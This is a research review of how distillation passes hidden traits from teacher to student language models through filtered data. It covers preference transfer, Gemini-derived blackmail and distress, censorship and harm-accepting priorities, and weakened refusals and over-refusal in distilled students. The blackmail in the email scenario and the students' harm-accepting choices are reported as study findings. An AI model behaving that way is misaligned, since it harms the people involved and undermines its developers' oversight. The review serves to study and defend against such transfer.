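Researchers also disagree about the optimiser's role. Blank and colleagues traced plain gradient descent's failure to transfer the trait to a small share of parameters with very large gradients, which masked a weak but consistent signal along the teacher vector. The trait did transfer when they froze those parameters and gave all the others the same learning rate. Yet Nief and colleagues report that plain gradient descent worked about as well as Adam, a result Blank and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce.

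### Explanations based on tokens

According to two earlier explanations, the numbers themselves carry the signal. Zur and colleagues proposed one of these, token entanglement, in 2025. A language model has many more tokens than dimensions in its final layer, so it can't adjust every token's probability independently. Making "owl" more likely may also make "087" more likely, and training on "087" may then make "owl" more likely. This would explain how an animal and a number could be linked without any shared meaning.

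Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still transferred when they left the entangled tokens out of training, so entanglement was not necessary. They traced most of the signal to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that excluding these positions from the training loss eliminated the effect.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not how learning a few numbers changes a student's answer about animals. The steering account addresses this. It also explains why students never named cats as their least favourite animal, a result that Blank and colleagues raise against entanglement. If training had simply made the word "cat" more likely, students should sometimes have given that answer too. The steering and divergence-token accounts are compatible, since a steering vector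 could cause the teacher to write different numbers at the positions of the divergence tokens.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between the trait and the numbers is accidental. They added random noise to the base model's weights before making the teacher and student from it. Noise should weaken meaningful associations and create more accidental ones. The transferred preference became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. However, they tried only one way of adding noise, and they acknowledge that noise may not drive the effect in ordinary models.

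### Students that learn a neighbouring trait

If a student learns a direction, it may also acquire other traits that lie in nearly the same direction. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured this for sets of 30 colours, cities and animals. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, the paper defines

$$SL(z, z') = E_q\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right],$$

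where $q$ ranges over ten questions such as "What's your favourite colour?" A positive value means that training on the teacher's numbers made the answer more likely.

Gains were larger within groups of similar traits in all 30 experimental conditions. The teacher's own trait gained the most in 24.7% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance among 30 answers, which reflects real transfer. In the other 75.3%, another answer gained more. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's preference for "green" more than for "emerald". A test that looks only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss a strong preference for a related one.

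After 43 training steps, students whose teachers preferred different colours had changed in much the same way, and nearly all had become less likely to answer "blue", the base model's usual favourite. The students diverged later, though not always towards their own teacher's colour. Compared with a control student, the student of a vermilion-loving teacher ended with a log-probability gain of 10.89 for "red" and only 0.16 for "vermilion". Like the models in the emergent misalignment experiments, it had learned something broader than its teacher's trait.

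Zhao and Zhong also compared possible predictors of these gains. The best overall was steering the base model with the shift caused by the teacher's instruction, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings. Similarity between the teachers' full number distributions (0.28 to 0.72) was a better predictor than measures based on entangled tokens (−0.13 to 0.44). Correlations can't establish what causes the transfer, but these fit an explanation that involves the whole distribution better than one based on a few special tokens.

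### Putting the trait into words

The teacher's instruction can be recovered, at least approximately, from the numbers the teacher generates. The method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) relies on the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted distribution matches the true one. The teacher is the base model given its instruction, so no other instruction can make the base model predict the numbers better on average, even if they look meaningless.

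Searching every possible instruction is impractical, so the researchers developed a shortcut called SALVE. It replaces the system prompt with 128 trainable vectors and adjusts them until the model predicts the numbers well. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt and builds the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predict the numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered text named the teacher's animal. One text described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven common prompt-optimisation methods never produced a prompt that named the animal.

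SALVE also recovered the trait from datasets that barely changed the student, including those from two Llama models, so the trait was present in the data even though ordinary training failed to pass it on. Hu and colleagues got those students to acquire it by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt, or by training only the embedding matrix, which turns each input token into a vector. Training the output matrix, which has the same number of parameters, had no comparable effect. The result therefore depends on which parameters are trained, not only on how many. Changing the embeddings of a fixed system prompt may work because it acts much like a new instruction.

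When the researchers diluted the biased lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same proportion of biased lists that began to change the student's preference. It was much less reliable with steered teachers, whose data may not fit any written instruction.

### How easily the effect disappears

Small changes to the experiment can remove the trait or make it much stronger. Nief and colleagues replaced the default system prompt with one that called the model Claude instead of Qwen, in both training and testing. At rank 8, the wolf preference rose from 20.8% to 65.6%, while the cat preference fell from 39.0% to 0.7%. Generating new lists with the same instruction also changed the result more than repeating the training did.

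Studies of the same model can disagree. Hadley and Gultepe found that Llama-3.1-8B students of instructed teachers named the target animal almost 100% of the time, while Nief and colleagues saw nearly no transfer in that model. The first study used 30,000 lists per animal and the second used 10,000, and their training also differed in other ways. Failing to find subliminal learning in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from it.

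*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tracked students throughout training and found that preferences could rise sharply and then fall again, and that some moved away from the teacher's trait. A developer who tests only the final student would miss a trait that was strong at an earlier checkpoint.

### Limiting drift from the base model

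Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to prevent transfer by penalising students for moving away from the base model early in training. In simplified form, their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}),$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the usual loss on the teacher's text. The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The researchers call this liminal training.

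They tested it on number lists and on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, written by teachers with a favourite animal. The table shows averages over five models, in percentage points:

| Change from the base model | Ordinary training | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of naming the animal, number lists | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Probability of naming the animal, mathematics | +3.3 | +0.9 |
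| Accuracy in mathematics | +23.0 | +22.2 |

Rewording the prompts or freezing the model's early layers worked less consistently. A penalty that started late suppressed the trait less than an early one and also reduced accuracy. This fits Zhao and Zhong's finding that broad shifts come early, although nobody has shown that the penalty works by blocking those shifts.

Some models' results differed greatly from the averages. The Gemma model acquired the strongest preferences from the mathematics data, and liminal training reduced its average gain from 13.3 points to 4.1, still more than most of the other models gained without protection. Llama-3-8B's improvement in mathematics fell from 34.8 points to 27.5, a large loss for suppressing a trait that had gained less than one point.

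## Why does removing bad examples not stop a trait from passing on?

Developers usually train a student on a teacher's answers to ordinary questions. If the teacher has a habit they dislike, they can delete the answers that show it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update posted in June 2026, Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team reported that this often works surprisingly poorly. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the stage in which a pretrained model learns to imitate written answers. Much of the other evidence on this question also comes from blog posts, preprints and company reports.

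An earlier update, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, gave the team reason to look at this stage of training. It compares the production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds of version scored very similarly on tests that included alignment dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at programming, so the fine-tuning data seem to matter a great deal for Gemini. The team does not extend this result to other model families, and one reader objected that Google's later safety training might be weak.

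### Three traits and four sets of answers

The team studied three traits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning, with another language model doing the scoring:

| Trait | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Date confusion | Summarise documents dated 2026 (800 prompts) | Share of responses that doubt it is really 2026 |
| Blackmail | A contrived scenario in which a model that handles a company's email could use an executive's affair as leverage | Share of responses that attempt blackmail |
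| Expressed distress | A conversation in which the user keeps telling the model it is wrong | Average intensity of negative emotion, from 0 to 10 |

To find out where the traits came from, the researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show the traits. They used four sets of answers to these prompts. One was Olmo's original data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set. The student and the prompts were the same every time, so any large difference between the results had to come from the answers.

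The answers accounted for most of the difference in date confusion and blackmail. The student acquired both traits from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not from Olmo's original ones. Students of the other teachers also tended to score higher when their teacher did. A teacher's score only roughly predicted its student's, however, because students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail.

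Distress, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own prompts to Olmo's, but changed little when they switched the teacher. The pretrained model seemed to matter too, because Olmo expressed much less distress than Gemini after training on the same data.

### Deleting an answer or replacing it

The researchers next tried to find which answers were responsible. They first mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the data. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail needed fewer Gemini answers.

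They then selected prompts by content. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date, and in 540 at least one involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with answers from the Olmo data removed the date confusion, and using Gemini's answers for only those prompts produced it. The same was true of the role-play prompts and blackmail. But deleting either set of prompts while keeping Gemini's other answers changed almost nothing.

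A weighted average shows how this could happen. Suppose the student's tendency to blackmail is an average of what its training answers suggest, weighted by how closely each prompt resembles the test. Let 500 role-play prompts have a weight of 1 each, and 9,500 other prompts a weight of 0.02 each, or 190 in total. The teacher's role-play answers suggest a blackmail rate of 30%, its other answers suggest 25%, and a clean teacher's answers all suggest 0%. The student's rate is then

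$$\frac{500\,r + 190\,o}{500 + 190},$$

where $r$ and $o$ are the rates suggested by the role-play answers and the other answers. Deleting the role-play prompts removes the 500 from the top and the bottom.

| Role-play prompts | Other prompts | Student's blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | Original teacher | 29% |
| Deleted | Original teacher | 25% |
| Clean teacher | Original teacher | 7% |
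| Original teacher | Clean teacher | 22% |

When the role-play prompts are removed, the student has no stronger evidence than the other answers, so even weak hints in them decide the result. When clean role-play answers are added instead, they outweigh those hints. The example uses made-up numbers and assumes, without explaining how, that the other answers hint at blackmail. It also shows that deletion tests whether the student can learn the trait without certain answers, while replacement also teaches it what to do instead. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge this difference and say that replacing answers changes the model more than removing them does.

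Almost every replacement the researchers tried affected the rate of blackmail, not just those involving role-play prompts. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts, raised the rate, although these were less than 1% of the data. The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play along with a role, and that the student learns this inclination. That is plausible, but they arrived at the role-play prompts by guessing which content might matter, and a developer facing a new trait would have to do the same.

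### An open replication

An independent researcher repeated the main experiments with open models. The distress experiment cost about $33, excluding filtering. The researcher used LoRA to train each student on a teacher's answers to 20,000 prompts from the same source as Olmo's. Each teacher came from a different model family than its student.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been trained as a chat model.

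| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Before distillation | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with Qwen answering the role-play prompts | 8.7% |

Three training runs on all of Gemma's answers gave blackmail rates between 21% and 31%. With that much variation, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from deletion, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the benefit from replacement. Even after replacement, the student blackmailed about four times as often as Qwen3.5-9B, the chat model that wrote the replacements.

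Nemotron has 120 billion parameters, though it uses only about 12 billion for each token. Its teacher has 31 billion, so Nemotron had far more room to store exceptions, and a lack of storage probably doesn't explain why it learned a broad tendency to blackmail. However, it was trained with LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, and this restriction could have played a part.

The second experiment concerned Chinese censorship. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a test on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before distillation and about 35% after training on Qwen's answers, even though the training data excluded every answer that a classifier flagged as sensitive to China. The classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 answers, so there was almost nothing on the subject to remove.

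The researcher then added 660 prompts about China. The student's denial rate rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to about 5% when Gemma 3 27B did. So about 3% of the data could produce or nearly remove the trait.

A developer who replaces one teacher's answers with another's may exchange one unwanted trait for another, and needs to test the student for both. Qwen3.5-9B was the clean teacher in the blackmail experiment but the censoring teacher in this one. Gemma 3 27B was honest about China, but the researcher had used it as the teacher in the distress experiment because it expresses so much distress.

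In the distress experiment, Gemma 3's student was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The researcher removed every prompt or response that a judge scored 1 or higher out of 10 for negative emotion, and the student still averaged 0.68. Combining several judges' decisions removed about twice as many responses but lowered the average only to 0.63. The student showed much milder distress than its teacher, but clearly more than a control student trained on a Llama model's answers.

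This differs from Google DeepMind's finding that the teacher barely affected distress. The replication used a teacher chosen for the trait, which may have made a difference easier to detect. The replication could not check date confusion because even Gemini 3 Flash showed none on its test, which may have been too weak.

### When a small student shows nothing

The replication also tested whether blackmail would pass on to two smaller students, and it did not. Qwen3.5-9B-Base blackmailed in 0–1% of runs. Llama 3.2 3B did so in one of 30 runs, about the same as before training.

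The researcher attributes the 3-billion-parameter model's result mostly to a lack of competence. In one version of the test, it wrote up to 80 emails in the names of every character in the story and sent none as itself. In a stricter version, 28 of 60 responses broke down into gibberish or stray formatting. But the model was not resistant to inherited traits in general, since it had readily learned to deny facts about China, which only requires answering a question.

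Competence explains the 9-billion-parameter student's result less well. That student followed the scenario, but in one example it labelled the emails about the affair as personal and ignored them. Nemotron, which did blackmail, used its tools just as inconsistently. Nemotron had also had chat training, which might have made a difference, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

A blackmail rate combines two quantities that a test should report separately:

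$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{notices the opportunity}) \times P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{notices}).$$

Suppose a small student notices an opportunity for blackmail in 2% of runs and takes it half the time, so its blackmail rate is 1%. A larger student that is equally willing but notices the opportunity in 60% of runs has a rate of 30%. A developer who tested only the small student would conclude that the training data were safe.

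Google DeepMind's researchers measured how often the models recognised an opportunity for blackmail and how often they acted on it. Olmo almost never recognised the opportunity, so its low blackmail rate is little evidence of how it would behave if it did. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers is better evidence, because it recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Gemini students and was the least likely to act on it.

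A small student can test training data only for traits it is able to show. For more demanding traits, a developer needs to confirm that the student can complete the task, and should then repeat the training with a more capable student before trusting a low score.

### Correct answers from a teacher with bad priorities

The teachers in these experiments differed in many ways besides the trait. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) controlled for this by making two versions of one teacher, Qwen3-32B. They trained one to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped achieve a goal, and the other to avoid that risk. Both versions and the original model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. They kept only the questions that all three models could answer correctly, and trained students from other base models on the correct answers.

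They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model has to choose between its operational objective and avoiding harm to people:

| Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student avoids harm | Granite-4.1-8B student avoids harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting version | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Original model | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-avoiding version | 58.7% | 51.5% |

Filtering out wrong or harmful answers would not have helped, because the data contained none. Tang and Yen looked for the signal in the divergence tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. These made up about 2% of the text and were mostly ordinary words, such as "spread" for one teacher and "hold" for the other. Excluding them from the training loss cut the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 points to 19.6, and between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Excluding the same number of random positions did not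 reliably reduce the gap. Much of the effect must therefore have come from the rest of the text, especially in the Qwen students.

Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the difference either, in any of nine combinations of paraphrasing model and student. This is consistent with the success of replacement in the blackmail experiments, because a paraphrase keeps most of the original teacher's choices about what to mention and in what order, while a new teacher starts from the prompt alone. Tang and Yen also found that some paraphrasing models introduced their own shifts in the students' behaviour.

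The difference also appeared with on-policy distillation, where there were no teacher-written answers for a developer to inspect. Students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often, by 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite.

The differences were smaller when the researchers repeated the main experiment with two versions of a Mistral teacher, and the Granite students hardly differed. The students' willingness to comply with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern with either teacher family. The researchers also gave the teachers their priorities deliberately, so the study shows that a teacher can pass on such a trait through correct answers, but not how often ordinary teachers do.

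*Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026), an informal post, reports a similar but less detailed result. The teacher was a Qwen model that favoured gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. Students based on Qwen, Gemma and Llama all learned to rationalise, and this could happen even when they trained on dilemmas in which neither option broke a rule.

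*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examines records of agents carrying out tasks, after filtering had removed the biased teacher's overt behaviour. The filtered records still differed obviously in style from the base model's. The biased teacher's plans ran to about 9–14 words, against 65 or 66 for the base model, and it made about one tool call where the base model made three or four. A simple classifier that only counted words could tell the two models' records apart perfectly. The biased teacher's remaining actions were, if anything, less consequential than the base model's, so a student that copied only those actions should have become more cautious.

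### What fills the gap?

Google DeepMind's post lists seven possible reasons why filtering fails. One is that pretraining had already established the trait, but this does not explain date confusion or blackmail, because training on Olmo's answers removed both. Four of the others are worth examining.

**The filter may miss mild examples.** A student might learn from faint versions of a trait and then show stronger ones, just as models in the emergent misalignment experiments went beyond their training tasks. Date confusion rose smoothly as Gemini answers were added, which fits this explanation because each answer would add a little evidence. The distress experiment fits too, since nearly all the responses that only the additional judges caught scored 1 or 2 out of 10. But if the filter's sensitivity were the main problem, removing those responses should have helped more than it did. The censorship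 result is also harder to explain this way, because only four in 20,000 answers were sensitive. Early follow-up work suggests that answers on politics in general may be responsible, which would mean the classifier covered too narrow a subject.

One possible explanation is that the student infers a persona from the answers it sees, the kind of assistant that would write them, and then behaves like that assistant everywhere. Removing the answers on one subject would barely change that persona, because thousands of other answers come from the same assistant.

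The student might pick up the trait by recognising the teacher and recalling what it learned about that teacher in pretraining. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on Claude Sonnet 4's answers called itself Claude in 52.8% of responses, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written answers. Three other teachers passed on little of their identity. In the replication, however, removing every response that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names stopped the student from identifying as Gemma but left it just as distressed. Tang and Yen's results are even clearer evidence against recognition, because the researchers had only just made the two teachers, so the students could not have learned about them in pretraining.

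The student could still infer a persona from the answers alone. This explanation fits most of the results, partly because it makes few detailed predictions. A single "Gemini-like" quality would be too simple an explanation, since the three traits responded differently to the same changes to the teacher and prompts. A sharper test would train many students on different mixtures of answers and check whether seemingly unrelated traits rise and fall together.

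One possible explanation is **underspecified data**. The transfer set may not show the student how to behave in the test, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining. This plausibly explains Gemini's distress, which depended more on the prompts and the pretrained model than on the teacher. It cannot fully explain the other traits. If the Llama student had fallen back on pretraining habits, it would have denied about 1% of the facts about China, but it denied 35%. Missing data may leave the behaviour unspecified, but something in the teacher's remaining answers then influences it.

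In the number-list experiments on subliminal learning, traits passed on reliably only between models that shared a base model. The same mechanism is unlikely here, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, and the replication and most of Tang and Yen's pairings crossed model families. However, divergence tokens play a role in both settings. Ordinary text transmits traits across model families better than numbers do, possibly because models from different families have learned similar meanings for ordinary words.

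The evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct, and different traits may have different causes. The persona account and the account based on mild examples are especially hard to tell apart. Researchers at Google DeepMind say they cannot tell which of the two explains why deleting the date and role-play prompts had so little effect.

### A censored teacher whose student stayed uncensored

CTGT, a company that builds specialised models for regulated industries, reported the opposite result for censorship. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an American open model. They tested both models on 152 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question concerned a sensitive Chinese subject, such as the famine during the Great Leap Forward, and the other concerned a similar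 event elsewhere, such as the Holodomor in Ukraine. Four language models from different companies scored the answers for censorship. Comparing the two scores in each pair distinguishes avoidance of sensitive Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss difficult ones.

On the 76 pairs about politics, the results were:

| Model | Censorship score, Chinese subjects | Censorship score, matched subjects | Average gap |
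|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

The DeepSeek-taught student showed no sign of its teacher's censorship. The student was measured carefully, using matched questions and an untrained baseline, but the result is less informative about distillation in general because the teacher had little opportunity to pass anything on during training.

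In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, explained that the method inserts a hint where the student's reasoning first goes wrong, then trains on about the next 100 tokens. According to *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an account of the study by the security vendor Penligent, DeepSeek wrote only the hints and the student wrote the continuations, but CTGT's own summary refers to training on DeepSeek's continuations. Penligent counts 176 such examples, which at 100 tokens each would come to under 18,000 tokens, compared with about 18 million tokens of complete teacher answers in the replication's distress experiment.

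The study's training data was also narrow in subject. It contained nothing sensitive about China, so several readers objected that the result was self-evident. One defender replied that the study was meant to test whether censorship could pass through unrelated data. That is a fair reply, but the student in the replication did learn to deny facts, even though its training data also contained almost nothing sensitive about China. The replication's 20,000 prompts covered many subjects, which give a teacher's habits of emphasis and omission more chances to appear than an options-pricing problem does.

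The students also differed. Llama 3.2 3B was a small base model with no chat training, so 20,000 answers could strongly shape how it responded to questions generally. GPT-OSS-120B already had established ways of responding, which a few hundred finance examples would be less likely to change. CTGT also trained a 20-billion-parameter student, but the version in its political results was its own teacher, so it does not show how a smaller student of DeepSeek would behave.

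Outsiders can check some of this because CTGT has published its questions, scoring rules and code, and people can query the 120-billion-parameter students online. cgorlla describes only the 20-billion-parameter model as open-weight. Semafor notes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the study covers a single pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT benefits commercially if companies feel safe about distillation, although it told Semafor that the models it sells do not use Chinese ones.

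A fairer comparison with the replication would be to train GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's complete answers to thousands of general questions, and Llama 3.2 3B on finance problems alone. If only GPT-OSS-120B became censored, the breadth of the data would be the likely cause, whereas if only Llama did, the choice of student model would matter more. CTGT plans a different test, with a Chinese teacher and a student from a Chinese model family such as Qwen.

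## Which intended behaviours does a student lose?

Distillation can fail to pass on a teacher's intended behaviours, even when it passes on unwanted ones. A teacher may refuse to help with a crime, or admit that it doesn't know an answer, while its student does neither. To show that distillation is responsible, a study has to compare the student with the teacher, to check that the teacher had the behaviour, and with an undistilled model of the same size, to check whether a small model would have lacked it anyway. The best undistilled model to use is the student itself before distillation.

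### Truthfulness and ethics in small students

Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, start from the premise that a student can predict text well and still be less trustworthy than its teacher. They measure truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For example, a truthful model should prefer San Francisco to China as the answer to where fortune cookies originated. They measure machine ethics by whether a model prefers, for example, a statement about repaying a loan to one about never repaying it. Each score is a log-odds ratio between the two options, and lower is better.

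The students were GPT-2 models taught by a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, and Qwen models taught by a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen. The researchers repaired each one using two different proxy datasets, and the table shows the better result:

| Student's parameters | Perplexity | Truthfulness before and after repair | Ethics before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120 million | 26.54 | 6.55 → 6.39 | −3.36 → −3.60 |
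| GPT-2, 340 million | 19.20 | 5.71 → 5.62 | −3.57 → −3.81 |
| GPT-2, 760 million | 16.49 | 6.29 → 5.99 | −3.51 → −3.81 |
| Qwen, 200 million | 41.20 | 5.57 → 5.27 | −3.35 → −3.61 |
| Qwen, 500 million | 34.15 | 5.41 → 5.15 | −3.41 → −3.64 |
| Qwen, 1.2 billion | 31.56 | 5.25 → 4.93 | −3.42 → −3.71 |

The study gives no scores for the teachers or for undistilled models of the same size, so it doesn't establish that these students lost anything. It does show that better text prediction is a poor guide to truthfulness, since the largest GPT-2 student had a much lower perplexity than the middle one but a worse truthfulness score.

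The repair changes the student's weights $\theta$ in one step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of a loss that favours the desirable answers, $\beta$ sets the step size and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The matrix $G$ measures how much each change in the weights would alter the student's predictions on the proxy dataset, which stands in for a transfer set that the developer may not have. Suppose two changes would reduce the loss equally, but $G$ is 9.9 for one and 0 for the other. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the repair moves the weights 100 times as far along the second, because that change doesn't alter the student's ordinary predictions.

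Across both proxy datasets, the scores improved by 1.6% to 8.6%, and perplexity worsened by at most 1.56%. The repair added no parameters, so the students had the capacity for at least this much improvement, but the gains are small. Lower scores are better, so they presumably compare the undesirable answer with the desirable one. If so, every student still favoured the false answers after the repair. The researchers measured preferences between prepared answers and leave open-ended writing to future work.

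### Refusals after reasoning distillation

Studies of refusals have better baselines. Many test smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model, R1. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the distilled model did worse than the original on every safety test. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found a systematic loss of safety in models distilled to improve their reasoning.

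*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models distilled from R1 with the models they started from. The distilled models were 2.17% less accurate at identifying risky content and scored 1.29% and 4.93% lower on two measures of refusal. On the second refusal measure, the six students averaged 50.65%, while the average including R1 was 53.01%. If all seven models counted equally, R1 scored about 67%, so the students on average also refused less than their teacher.

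The loss can be much larger on adversarial prompts. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* that the safety score on one set of these prompts fell from 80% for ordinary chat models to 20% for distilled reasoning models. They also report losses in five other areas, but those figures come from models trained by other methods.

The audit also found the opposite error, excessive refusal. Models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning refused 82.73% of harmless ethics questions, up from 0.52%, and their accuracy fell from 59.14% to 25.72%. A high refusal rate therefore does not by itself show that a student kept its teacher's judgement about when to refuse.

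A distilled model's refusals can also be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, on some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter R1 student could determine whether the model refused. Opening sentences with similar meanings consistently led to different outcomes. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually.

### Missing examples, overwriting or too little capacity?

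A student might fail to refuse because the transfer set never showed it how, because training overwrote refusals it already had, or because it was too small to learn them. These causes call for different remedies:

| Cause | Student before distillation | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | Does not refuse reliably | Add suitable examples |
| Overwriting | Refuses | Limit the change, or train on refusals again |
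| Too little capacity | Can't learn to refuse reliably, whatever the training | Use a larger student |

The clearest evidence for overwriting comes from Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small chat models that already refused most harmful requests and distilled larger models into them on ordinary instructions. In one version, the training text included the formatting markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. In the other, it did not. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test:

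| Student | Before distillation | Distilled without chat formatting | Distilled with chat formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |

Distillation didn't change the models' size, so size can't explain the change in behaviour. On SORRY-Bench with chat formatting, distillation raised the Gemma student's compliance from 16.04% to 51.36%. Fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher raised it to 53.18%, so the damage did not depend on the teacher's soft labels. But for the Llama student on HarmBench, distillation did more harm than ordinary fine-tuning.

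Budathoki and colleagues' figures suggest that the combination of teacher and student formats matters more than the student's format alone, which they conclude is the main cause. The Gemma student's compliance on SORRY-Bench was 18.33% when only the student used chat formatting and 16.90% when only the teacher did. The large loss appeared when both used it. Students trained with mismatched formats may also have learned less from the teacher overall, but the researchers give no task scores to check this.

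Overwriting can happen even when a model teaches itself. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that repeated self-distillation on harmless data can erode safety, although each student is as large as its teacher.

Some distillation methods probably overwrite more of the original model than others. *aiXamine* (2026) compared the final-layer activations of distilled models with those of the original models on 50 prompts. The activations were nearly unrelated after distillation from R1 but very similar after another method. The prompts came from a sentiment classification test, so the comparison doesn't show whether refusals changed too.

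Adding safety examples can make a student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes three models that became easier to jailbreak, or trick into harmful answers, after training on a teacher's refusals. When the researchers trained on only the simple refusals, the jailbreak rate fell by 6.67 percentage points for a Llama model and 1.71 for a Qwen model, both with 8 billion parameters, but still rose by 6.98 for a Gemma model with 2 billion. All three also became worse at mathematics.

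A reasoning model can give a safe final answer after reasoning that a student should not copy. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students trained on R1's safe responses remained easy to attack. It identified five risky patterns in the reasoning, including a lack of safety awareness. Removing every response that contained one of these patterns would have left only 6.6% of the data.

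Whether a student keeps its teacher's safe behaviour also depends on how it is trained. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that had learned safe behaviour during pretraining, and a student of the same size that had not. On-policy distillation passed on much of the teacher's resistance to attack. Training on the teacher's text worked less well and could leave the student less resistant than ordinary safety training would have. As with other mistakes, on-policy training lets the teacher correct harmful answers that the student has begun.

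The evidence that students are too small is weak. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was the smallest of the three jailbreak students, but it also came from a different family. More safety training raised the six R1 students' score on the second refusal measure from 50.65% to 65.88% and made them safer overall than the models they started from. *ThinkSafe* (2026) proposes that students can often still reason about safety but have a stronger tendency to follow instructions. Its method therefore prompts the student to write its own safety reasoning, then trains it on the responses that pass a filter.

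That proposal fits a result from *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), which traces some of its students' unsafe answers to behaviour retained from their base models. The students could produce safer answers than they usually did, and generating several answers and filtering out those typical of the base model improved safety. Distillation can therefore remove refusals the student already had, and it can also leave old unsafe behaviour in place.

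### How imitation teaches a student to guess

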